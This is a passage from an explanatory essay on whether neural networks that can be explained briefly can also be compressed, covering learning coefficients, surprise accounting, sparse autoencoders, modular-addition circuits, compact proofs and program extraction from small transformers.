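In the first row, λ is half the number of parameters, as it is for every model that meets the classical assumptions. The multiplicity is 1 in all three rows. A loss of w₁²w₂², where two crossing lines are equally flat, has multiplicity 2, which gives the volume an extra factor of −log ε.

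The proof builds a two-part code. Sender and receiver first agree on a finite list of functions, long enough that everything the network's architecture can compute is within ε of some entry. They give each entry a codeword of length log(total volume / V(ε)), so a function that occupies a large share of the parameter space gets a short codeword. Then they choose ε. An excess loss of ε on each of n data points adds nε to the message, so with ε close to 1/n the excess stays bounded however much data there is. A finer list would lengthen the codewords for no gain. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume formula gives the theorem:

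R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

R_n is the excess code length, the number of bits the message takes beyond what a sender who knew the true source of the data would need. O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Under the classical assumptions, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier estimate. For a network with redundant parameters, λ is smaller than d/2, possibly much smaller. With a million parameters and a million data points, the classical formula gives about 10 million bits. If λ were 1,000, the leading term would be about 20,000 bits.

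A small λ does not directly mean that someone could make the network smaller. The theorem guarantees that a code exists, but the code depends on a shared list of functions that nobody could write out for a real network. The receiver also already has the architecture, and after decoding the message still runs a network with all d parameters, so at best the theorem is about bits of storage. The remainder is bounded only with respect to n, so it may also be large for a network with billions of parameters.

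The trade-off in the weather record appears here too. Near a minimum with average loss L, the total length is roughly nL + λ log n. When data are scarce, a simple solution with a higher loss can give the shorter total. As n grows, a more complex solution with a lower loss gives the shorter total instead, and the switch can be sudden. Urdshals and colleagues point out that this can happen in a single network with a fixed number of parameters.

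### Testing the theory on language models

The theorem concerns the best solution in the whole parameter space, but engineers have one particular trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ that uses only the volume near that network's parameters. Informally, it is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. To estimate it, software makes many small random changes to the weights while a penalty keeps them close to their trained values. It then records how far the loss rises on average:

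estimate = nβ × (average loss after the changes − original loss)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss hardly moves, the coefficient is small. On deep linear networks, which have no step that cuts off negative values and whose coefficients mathematicians can calculate, Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks nobody knows the right answer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even for networks with three layers, some of the known results are only upper limits.

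Urdshals and colleagues then asked whether the coefficient predicts how well practical compression works. Their argument for quantization is informal. Rounding each weight to a grid with spacing h replaces a point in parameter space with a small cell of volume about h^d. If the cell's volume has to be no larger than V(ε), the number of bits per weight comes to about

b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

so a network with a larger λ should need more bits per weight. But a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the low-loss region. Take the second loss in the table above, w₁², and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. The volume condition allows a spacing of about a tenth. Yet w₁ has to be correct to within a hundredth, and a grid with the same spacing in both directions cannot benefit from the freedom in w₂. Ordinary quantization may therefore need many more bits than the formula gives.

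Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved at many points in training. They rounded every weight to one of several evenly spaced levels, chose the range that did the least damage, and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. For every model size, the number of levels needed rose nearly linearly with the estimated coefficient over a stretch of training. The linear fits, which excluded some of the saved copies, had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

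The results for factorization, which replaces a large weight matrix with a product of thinner ones, were weaker. The share of parameters that had to remain mostly rose with the coefficient, though it levelled off late in training in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smallest models gave little evidence either way, because most of their parameters are in the tables that convert between words and numbers, which the experiment did not change. The experimenters also deleted attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) at random and retrained the models, but they did not plot the loss curves against the coefficient because the curves were too jagged.

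The straight-line fits are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests. Within each model, the coefficient and the number of levels both tend to rise during training, and two quantities that rise smoothly together will correlate well whatever the reason. The formula also relates λ to bits, which are the logarithm of the number of levels, while the results section reports lines for the number of levels. Both plots can look straight over a short range, but the formula predicts a straight line only for bits. Finally, the theory concerns very small errors, whereas a loss increase of 0.5, in the usual units, lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 40% on a typical token.

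A bigger problem is that the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues themselves list as unrealistic. If λ is 500 and the data points are a hundred billion tokens, the leading term λ log₂ n is about 18,000 bits. Taken literally, this estimate means that a few kilobytes would describe what a model with billions of parameters has learned. The estimates also change with the settings of the sampling procedure, so it is only safe to compare them within one model across its training. The theory also assumes that data points are independent, which the words of a text are not, and it doesn't yet cover fine-tuning after pretraining.

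So the experiments support the claim that networks with larger estimated coefficients tend to be harder to compress, but we can't yet use them to determine how small a given language model could be. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes an alternative that estimates the volume itself instead of its exponent, which allows comparisons between unrelated networks.

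### The length of an explanation

All of these codes describe a network's function, or the data the network has fitted. None of them describes why the network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a way of counting that does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures an explanation by how much surprise it leaves:

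total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences in the explanation. The second measures, in bits, how improbable the observed behaviour is to someone who accepts the explanation. The sum resembles a two-part code, but it accounts for a fact about a particular mechanism.

ARC's example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. Its upper and lower halves take the same eight inputs, and each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

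With no explanation, each TRUE carries 1 bit of surprise, like a fair coin landing heads, and the total is 256 bits. If the explanation says that the final gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3) bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Saying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half lacks one. In later layers the two halves match. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding gate inputs. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The resulting saving barely offsets the 15 bits.

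Finally, wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", so the lower half always computes the opposite of the upper half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
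|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC's writer chose the upper half of the circuit at random and negated it to make the lower half, so the circuit should have no other pattern.

The smallest replacement for this circuit is the constant TRUE, which has no gates, and a program of a few bits can print it. The whole circuit takes 45 bits to write down if the reader knows the layout: 15 for the gates and 30 for whether each gate input has a NOT. The 23-bit explanation is between the two in length. It does not specify the other 22 bits, so it applies to about four million circuits, all of which always output TRUE.

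For this circuit, the length of the explanation and the size of the smallest replacement are different quantities. The bound from the previous section still holds, since an exact description of the function takes at least a few bits, but it gives almost no information about how long an explanation of why the function is constant must be. One can also find the replacement without the explanation, by trying all 256 inputs.

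The gap grows with the circuit. With N gates in each half, the same counting gives 3N + 2 bits, so the explanation for a circuit with a million gates in each half would take about 3 million bits, while the replacement would still be the constant TRUE. The sentence "the lower half is the negation of the upper half" would stay the same length. Surprise accounting counts bits for every coincidence the sentence describes, whereas an ordinary description length counts the bits in the sentence itself, so anyone who calls an explanation "short" has to say which measure they mean.

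The starting figure of 256 bits is debatable because it treats the outputs as independent, even though the 45 bits that specify the small circuit already determine all of them. The accounting always depends on what one takes as random by default. ARC assumes there is no structure until someone points it out, just as people estimate without proof that one in ten digits of π is zero. ARC prefers this to formal proof for large networks because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between the parts.

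If a network has simply memorized a list of facts, a table of that list is a good enough explanation under this method, provided that no other explanation has a lower total description length. The network could then have a complete explanation about as long as the list.

### Scoring explanations by their length

Some researchers have tried to use description length to choose between explanations of real networks. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to use as few entries as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to minimize the number of bits instead, and called the result an MDL-SAE. If k entries are active out of D, and each active entry needs a strength of B bits, then one token's activations take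 at most about

k · (B + log₂ D) bits

An existing autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 entries active and 7-bit strengths, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text would have only one active entry at a time, but by Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula it would need about 2,006 bits, still more than the autoencoder. They report 13,993 bits because they multiply 7 by log₂ D, where D is the number of dictionary entries, but their formula adds the two.

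These figures exclude the dictionary, which holds 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. At about 4,000 bits saved per token, the savings offset the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. The comparison also slightly favors the autoencoder, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the activations' variance.

The dictionary that takes the fewest bits may not be the one with the fewest active entries. Suppose that "big" and "blue" each apply to 10% of objects, independently. Adding a third entry for "big and blue" reduces the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19, but slightly increases the number of bits, from 0.938 to 0.954, so the shorter code has only the two simple concepts. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, the sparsest ones had entries that resembled whole digits, and the densest had small fragments.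 The one with the shortest description had pen strokes, which people would probably find the most natural parts.

But this code describes the activations at one layer for each token, not how the weights produced them. A receiver with the complete message could not run the network on a new sentence, so the code cannot replace the network, however short it is.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) applies the principle to the mechanism as well. It treats a network as a wiring diagram of parts and requires an explanation to be detailed enough for a reader to reconstruct what each part does, within a set tolerance. It prefers the shortest explanation that meets this requirement. The length includes both the description of the wiring and parts and the description of how those parts relate to concepts the reader already has. Rewriting a network in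 simpler parts therefore shortens the explanation only if it saves more on the first description than it adds to the second. If new parts shorten the first by 10,000 bits but lengthen the second by 12,000, the network is more compressed but harder to understand.

The main text of the paper contains proofs but no experiments. Software can calculate and reduce the representation cost, but the interpretation cost is the hardest quantity to measure because it depends on the reader, and the main text does not measure it. Instead, Gauderis and colleagues choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts they expect people to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If that expectation is right, compression is guaranteed to make the explanation shorter. The approach relies on their conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems.

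## When small networks were fully explained, could they be shrunk?

Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely, so we can check directly whether those networks could be made smaller. The best-known one does addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, totals wrap round to 0 when they reach 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and then worked out how it adds. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 51 comes after 50. It scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its output. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters.

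### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into a set of angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and for this the network uses the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. Using the identities a second time gives a score for each candidate answer c:

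score(c) = sum over k of α_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where α_k is the weight of frequency k. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely relies on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For the sum 100 + 50, with each of the five frequencies given a weight of 1, the right answer is 37 and the difference a + b − c is 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. For the answer 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, score about 2.6. A single frequency would give a much smaller margin. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answers 29 and 45 would score 0.998 and the right one would score 1, so a slight error could make a wrong answer score highest.

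Nanda and colleagues tested this account by rewriting the scores for all the sums as a mixture of waves and deleting every wave outside the five frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, so the part they had not explained was making the network slightly worse. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. They also replaced the scores with the formula, fitting only the five weights. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores, and its loss on sums outside the training set was about a fifth of the network's.

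Deleting waves does not make the network smaller, because the full network has to compute the scores first. The formula can run without the network. It contains ten numbers (five frequencies and five weights) and takes 565 cosines to score all the candidates, while the network takes hundreds of thousands of arithmetic steps. The formula is therefore smaller by all three measures of size, and the inference from a short explanation to a smaller network holds if only the right answers matter. Reproducing the network's exact scores would also require describing the other 5% of the variance, and nobody has a short description of that.

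The explanation also shows how to shrink some of the weights. Two matrices with 80,000 parameters in total turn the activity of the 512 hidden units into 113 scores. Nanda and colleagues found that only ten directions in that activity matter, two for each frequency, and that the loss halved when they kept only these directions. Two smaller matrices with 6,250 parameters in total could therefore do the same job, apart from a small contribution that bypasses the hidden units.

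But nobody needs the explanation to find a small replacement. Let s be a + b, and let σ replace negative values with zero, as before. Then

r = s − 113 · (σ(s − 112) − σ(s − 113))

is the right answer for every pair, because the bracket is 0 for totals up to 112 and 1 for larger ones. A network built on this formula needs 113 parameters to turn the symbols into numbers. It needs another 226 to give each candidate c the score 2cr − c², which is highest when c equals r. That makes about 350 parameters in all, some 650 times fewer than in the trained network, and it involves no angles. The trained network could shrink because its task has a short rule, which would be true even if the network did the task in some other way.

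The number of parameters was no guide to the length of the explanation either. The network has 227,000 parameters throughout training. For roughly the first 1,400 steps, it memorizes its 3,800 or so training sums and does badly on the rest, so a complete explanation at that stage would probably have to include something like a list of the memorized sums. The rotation mechanism then forms gradually, while a penalty on large weights favours it over the memorized answers. Between about step 9,400 and step 14,000, the memorized answers fade and accuracy on new sums jumps to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

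### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations more strictly, by asking whether understanding a network lets someone prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input. The networks read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no hidden layer, and its dimensions imply 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy.

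The explanation is simple. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 10, 50, 49 and 3, about 77% of the weight goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so 50 gets the highest score.

A proof in this setting consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that the calculated value never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the arithmetic steps in the calculation.

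The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. It requires no understanding and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof relies on a mathematical property of networks with this design. To show that the network is right on 10, 50, 49 and 3, it is enough to show that it is right on inputs made up only of 50 (the largest number), 3 (the last number) and at most one of 10 and 49. The number of cases then grows with the cube of 64 instead of the fourth power. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.

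The shortest proofs use more of the explanation. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the most damaging one in the group. Some also replace the 64-by-64 table of attention strengths with a rank-one version, in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. This reduces the numbers needed from 4,096 to 128.

| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy proved |
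|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers grouped together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also a rank-one attention table | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Also a cheaper estimate of the table's errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The rank-one proof takes slightly more steps than the one above it, but its number of steps would grow more slowly as the range of numbers increases. The advantage over brute force also grows with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ steps for the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The proof for three numbers takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4%.

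Overall, the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Gross and colleagues measured faithfulness by how close each network's attention table was to rank one. The relationship between faithfulness and tightness was moderate, with an R² of 0.41 in the family of proofs where it was clearest. People can therefore grade an explanation by the accuracy they can prove from it, provided they compare proofs of equal length.

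Gross and colleagues also counted how many values a proof still needs from the network after using all the structure in the explanation, which they call the unexplained dimensionality. It is about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the three-number proof and 2¹² for the rank-one proof. The last figure, 4,096, is also the number of entries in the table that controls copying. In that table, almost every number raises its own score more than any other's, but Gross and colleagues found no way to establish this with less computation than multiplying out the matrices and checking the entries. The network has only 8,320 parameters, so by this count the explanation accounts for only about half of them.

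### Small errors that no short argument removes

The rank-one table is a very good approximation, since the one component it keeps is about 620 times larger than the next. But the network builds the table by multiplying several matrices, and Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by approximating each matrix separately. Each approximation had a small error, but they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

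A simpler sum has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 parts of a network each contribute an error of size 0.01, with a random sign. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3 in size. A proof that doesn't use the signs can only guarantee that the total is at most 10 in size. Listing all 1,000 signs would give a tighter bound, but the proof would no longer be short.

Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up. If they are right, a short explanation can be accurate even when proving its accuracy requires a long calculation. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, as ARC's surprise accounting does.

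So a proof's length is different from both the size of the network and the length of a program that does the same job. When the task grows from four numbers to 20, the program, "return the largest", stays the same. The network needs 16 more positions, which add 512 parameters (6%) if its width stays the same. The three-number proof becomes 16 times longer, and the brute-force proof becomes 2¹⁰¹ times longer.

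Like the dose limit, a minimum accuracy is a single property, so a proof of it cannot be used in place of the network. Most of the proof checks that these particular weights have the property, so a long proof isn't evidence that the network is hard to shrink. Verifying one of these networks takes millions of steps even with the shortcuts, but a single line of code can do the network's task, finding the largest number, without error.

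### A hidden layer that computes an integral

Nanda and colleagues described what the hidden layer of their addition network receives and what it outputs, but not how it computes the output. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains this step for a similar network, which adds modulo 59 and always gives its two inputs equal attention. Averaging the inputs produces a wave at half the angle the answer requires, so the hidden layer has to double the angle.

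Each of the 512 hidden units has its own phase φ, which is an angle that shifts the wave. The unit computes σ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), where k now includes the factor 2π/59. It adds this value to the score of candidate c, multiplied by cos(kc + 2φ). The phases of the units are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and the exact area is

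∫ σ(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ going once around the circle. The right-hand side has the same form as the scores in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. The actual scores also include a factor of |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which doesn't depend on c.

Earlier researchers had tried every pair of inputs to confirm that the layer doubles the angle. The integral allows a check that needs less computation. The maximum error in approximating the area with rectangles depends on the rectangles' widths and positions and on how steep the curve is. The slope of the curves here never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so one pass over the hidden units gives an error bound for all inputs. The computation this takes grows no faster than the number of parameters.

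The resulting bounds on the relative error range from 48% to 70% for the network's four main frequencies. Yip and colleagues computed the actual errors by brute force and found them to be 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the integral captures something real about the layer, but these bounds are more than ten times too high. The rectangles overestimate the area under some stretches of the curve and underestimate it under others, and Yip and colleagues had no way to show with little computation how far these errors cancel out. The attention table posed much the same difficulty.

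They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, the input and output frequencies matched in every hidden unit. In those 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The integral also suggests how to build a smaller layer. The trained network has about 128 unevenly spaced hidden units for each frequency. By a standard Fourier calculation, 16 evenly spaced units would approximate the integral to within 4%, so 64 units could replace 512. A real replacement would also have to handle input pairs for which cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, because the main waves then barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. The trained network handles these pairs with weaker waves at twice the main frequency, which earlier descriptions of such networks had missed.

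### Turning trained networks into code

Nanda and colleagues did much of their analysis by hand. Automated methods can cover many tasks, which gives a rough idea of how often a complete explanation can be found.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied networks that read a list one item at a time while updating an internal state. For each of 62 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest such network that got every test example right. Their software, MIPS, then sorted the network's states into clusters, tried to label the clusters with whole numbers or strings of bits, and searched for the shortest formulas that connect one state to the next. In the network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS used these clusters to write a Python program that adds by the school method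 of carrying the 1.

MIPS produced a completely accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The rules for the other 30 are not noticeably longer. MIPS succeeded with addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and with running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on the largest number so far, the smallest number so far and balanced brackets. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes. Some networks had such noisy states that a few entries in the extracted table were wrong, and no simple formula fits such a table. Others, such as those that find the most frequent number, store information in continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. So the failures are probably better evidence about MIPS than about the networks. The success rate applies only to networks that do their task perfectly, because Michaud and colleagues discarded every task on which training did not achieve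 this.

Unlike the addition networks, these were already about as small as their designers could make them. The smallest network they found for repeating the number from k steps back stores k + 1 numbers, the least that the task requires. Hardly anything is left to remove, but a program of about a dozen lines explains the network completely. The example is consistent with the inference from size, because the program isn't much shorter than the network, but it refutes the looser claim that a network that can't shrink must be impossible to understand.

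Michaud and colleagues also made an explanation clearer without making the network smaller. The program they got from a network that adds the last five numbers was full of puzzling constants, such as 198 and 483. They then changed the coordinates of the network's state, which leaves its outputs the same. At each step, the new program shifts five stored numbers along by one place and adds them up. Both programs have five variables and the same number of lines.

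Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble a transformer's, such as selecting earlier items that match the current one and averaging them. The method first translates the whole network into RASP. This translation is exact if the step that rescales the network's activations is close enough to linear. The translation's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the software then deletes every part it can without changing the outputs much, and replaces tables of numbers with simple operations where possible. Huang and colleagues count the final program as a success if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

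One of their four-layer networks finds the most frequent character in a string. Its full translation has 16,201,616 lines, but three of them were enough. For a one-layer network that does the same task, the 56-line translation was reduced to an equivalent three-line program, which counts the characters and picks the most common. The length of a full translation is a poor measure of how complicated the algorithm is, because it mostly depends on how many routes information can take through the layers. The number of lines is also an imperfect measure, since a single line can contain a large table.

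The method's success depended largely on how well the network handled inputs longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of fewer than 50 items and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule). The method found programs for all eight tasks and nine of those languages. It found none for the other three tasks and three languages, where the networks failed on longer inputs.

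Researchers have begun to do something similar with parts of language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes software that has a language model write Python programs to imitate attention heads, and reports that these programs can replace a substantial fraction of attention patterns without much change in behaviour. The rest of the model still has to run as before.

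### Small networks that resist explanation

These cases agree with the inference, but the way they were chosen made that likely. Researchers mostly picked tasks that have a short rule, because they wanted to know whether the network had found it, and they often used networks far larger than the rule requires. Such networks can be expected to have short explanations and to be shrinkable. The cases are weak evidence about a network trained on ordinary text, for which nobody knows of a short rule.

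Networks that resist explanation would be more informative, and Huang and colleagues found some. They tried again with the networks that had failed on longer inputs, this time seeking only a program that matched each network on inputs of the lengths used in training. They found such programs for some networks but not for others, even though the others performed well at those lengths. They think the networks without programs may have complex mechanisms that no short program can describe. These networks are transformers of about the same size as the ones that yielded short programs, so size does not explain the difference.

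But these networks could still be shrunk. Each one does a task with a known short rule, and does it well on inputs of familiar length. A programmer could replace the network with the rule and lose little, just as the 350-parameter network can replace the one with 227,000. Shrinking a network requires only an output-faithful explanation, and the explanation missing here is a mechanism-faithful one.

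The mechanism may also be simple but described in the wrong terms. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked much harder to explain than networks that add. When researchers broke them down into the waves that work for addition, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the choice of waves. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplication becomes addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³ = 27, which leaves a remainder of 6, just as 4 × 5 = 20 does. With waves that follow the exponents, the multiplication networks use only a few frequencies, much like the addition networks. Some of the transformers that gave no RASP program may likewise have a short description in another language.

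## Are explanations of language models shorter than the models?

For each small network in the previous section, a programmer could write the rule in a few lines, but nobody has a short program that predicts ordinary text well. Researchers therefore break language models into parts and describe the parts. Whether the description is shorter than the model depends on how they measure length.

### Which length to count

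Sharkey's agenda proposed to build explanations from sparse autoencoders. He reasoned that these descriptions are short because few of an autoencoder's dictionary entries are active on any one input. In the comments on the agenda, Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, objected that this sparsity comes with more entries in total and a higher loss. He doubted that such a description could be much shorter than the network's own parameters.

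Sharkey answered that an explanation should describe the network together with its behaviour on a dataset. Different texts use different parts of the weights, so a complete record would list how each piece of text interacts with each weight, and its size would grow with the product of the two. A description can be longer than the network and still be shorter than this record. In his view, training a smaller network that performs as well would therefore not shorten the description. The smaller network would presumably do as many computations with fewer weights, and the description would still have to cover each computation.

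Jenner found it hard to define the length of an explanation. Listing which "parts" are "active" on each text and then compressing the list gives a definite length only after somebody has defined "parts", "active" and the compression method. If any program may count as a description, the shortest one probably looks nothing like an autoencoder. If the description has to be a circuit of additions and multiplications, one can count its connections, but Jenner saw no clear reason to expect an autoencoder to have fewer than the original network, let alone fewer than a pruned version of it. Sharkey agreed that he had no formal definition.

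Running the network on the texts regenerates the whole record, so the record can be described in no more space than the network, the texts and a short program take up together. A longer description helps only a reader who cannot do all that computation, just as facts about gliders help someone who cannot compute every step of the Game of Life.

Jason Gross, the first author of the work on proofs about networks that find the largest number, suggested using formal proof to supply the missing definition. A proof about a network's behaviour on a dataset has a definite length, which Gross compares with the length of a full record of running the network on every input. By that standard, Gross's quickest proofs are short, even though they take millions of steps and the network has only a few thousand parameters.

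Lucius Bushnaq, who has developed several interpretability methods with Sharkey, did not consider the trade-off between length and accuracy central. In another online exchange, he said he wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. Gross replied that a 17th-century scholar who knew how sparks form and how petrol burns would eventually accept a complete frame-by-frame account of the moving car, and that the only remaining task would be for one person to hold it all in mind. He added that people already know the building blocks of neural networks, which are simple operations on numbers.

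An account of combustion engines can be short because it covers thousands of kinds of car and fully specifies none of them. A similarly general explanation of a language model can't replace the model, so its shortness doesn't imply that the model could be made smaller. That inference applies to explanations that fully specify a particular model, as a blueprint specifies a Toyota Corolla.

### Superposition

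Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers per token, but the model seems to distinguish far more than 768 concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap because there are more than 768 of them. Overlapping concepts interfere with each other, but *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that this reduces performance only slightly if each concept is rarely active.

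A network can store three concepts in two numbers by giving each concept a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart. It adds up the directions of the concepts that are present and stores the sum as a pair of numbers. To read a concept back, it measures how far the stored pair points in that concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, which become ½, ½ and 0, so each of the two comes back at half strength.

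In a network with superposition, a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts, so a list of what each unit does is long and confusing. A sparse autoencoder undoes the overlap by giving every concept its own entry, so it is often larger than what it describes. The GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 entries has a dictionary of 19 million numbers, and the encoder, which computes which entries are active, has another 19 million. The entire GPT-2 layer has about 7 million parameters. Rewarding only accuracy and sparsity favours even wider dictionaries, so Ayonrinde and colleagues minimized bits instead. The primer also mentions designing networks with less superposition as an alternative.

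Some of an explanation's extra length may come from the method used to find it rather than from the model. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Bushnaq called superposition a confused concept and described an imaginary network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers work out which animal the user wants and describe it with fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The later layers draw from those numbers and contain nothing that stands for a giraffe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably still find separate entries for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one would add an entry for fat giraffes. The fifty numbers describe these layers better and more briefly. Someone who set them by hand could even get a drawing of a unicorn, though the training data had none.

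The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A layer does not have enough numbers to give every task its own fifty variables, so tasks have to share numbers, and a sparse dictionary is a sensible way to separate them. Sam Marks added that he and two collaborators had trained autoencoders on a small Pythia model with random weights. Most of the dictionary entries showed no pattern, and the best ones responded to single tokens. The entries found in trained models therefore reflect more than regularities in the text, but the experiment does not show whether fifty variables or a thousand entries would better describe a particular layer.

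### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a model's weights instead of its activations. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a parameter subcomponent, consists of two lists of numbers, v and u. It measures how strongly the pattern v is present in the input and adds the pattern u to the output in proportion. A 768-by-768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, while each of its subcomponents holds 1,536. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows, which allows for superposition.

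A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their subcomponents to meet four requirements:

1. Together they add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder that should not matter.
2. As few as possible matter for any one token.
3. Weakening or removing the others, in any combination, barely changes the output.
4. Each is as simple as possible.

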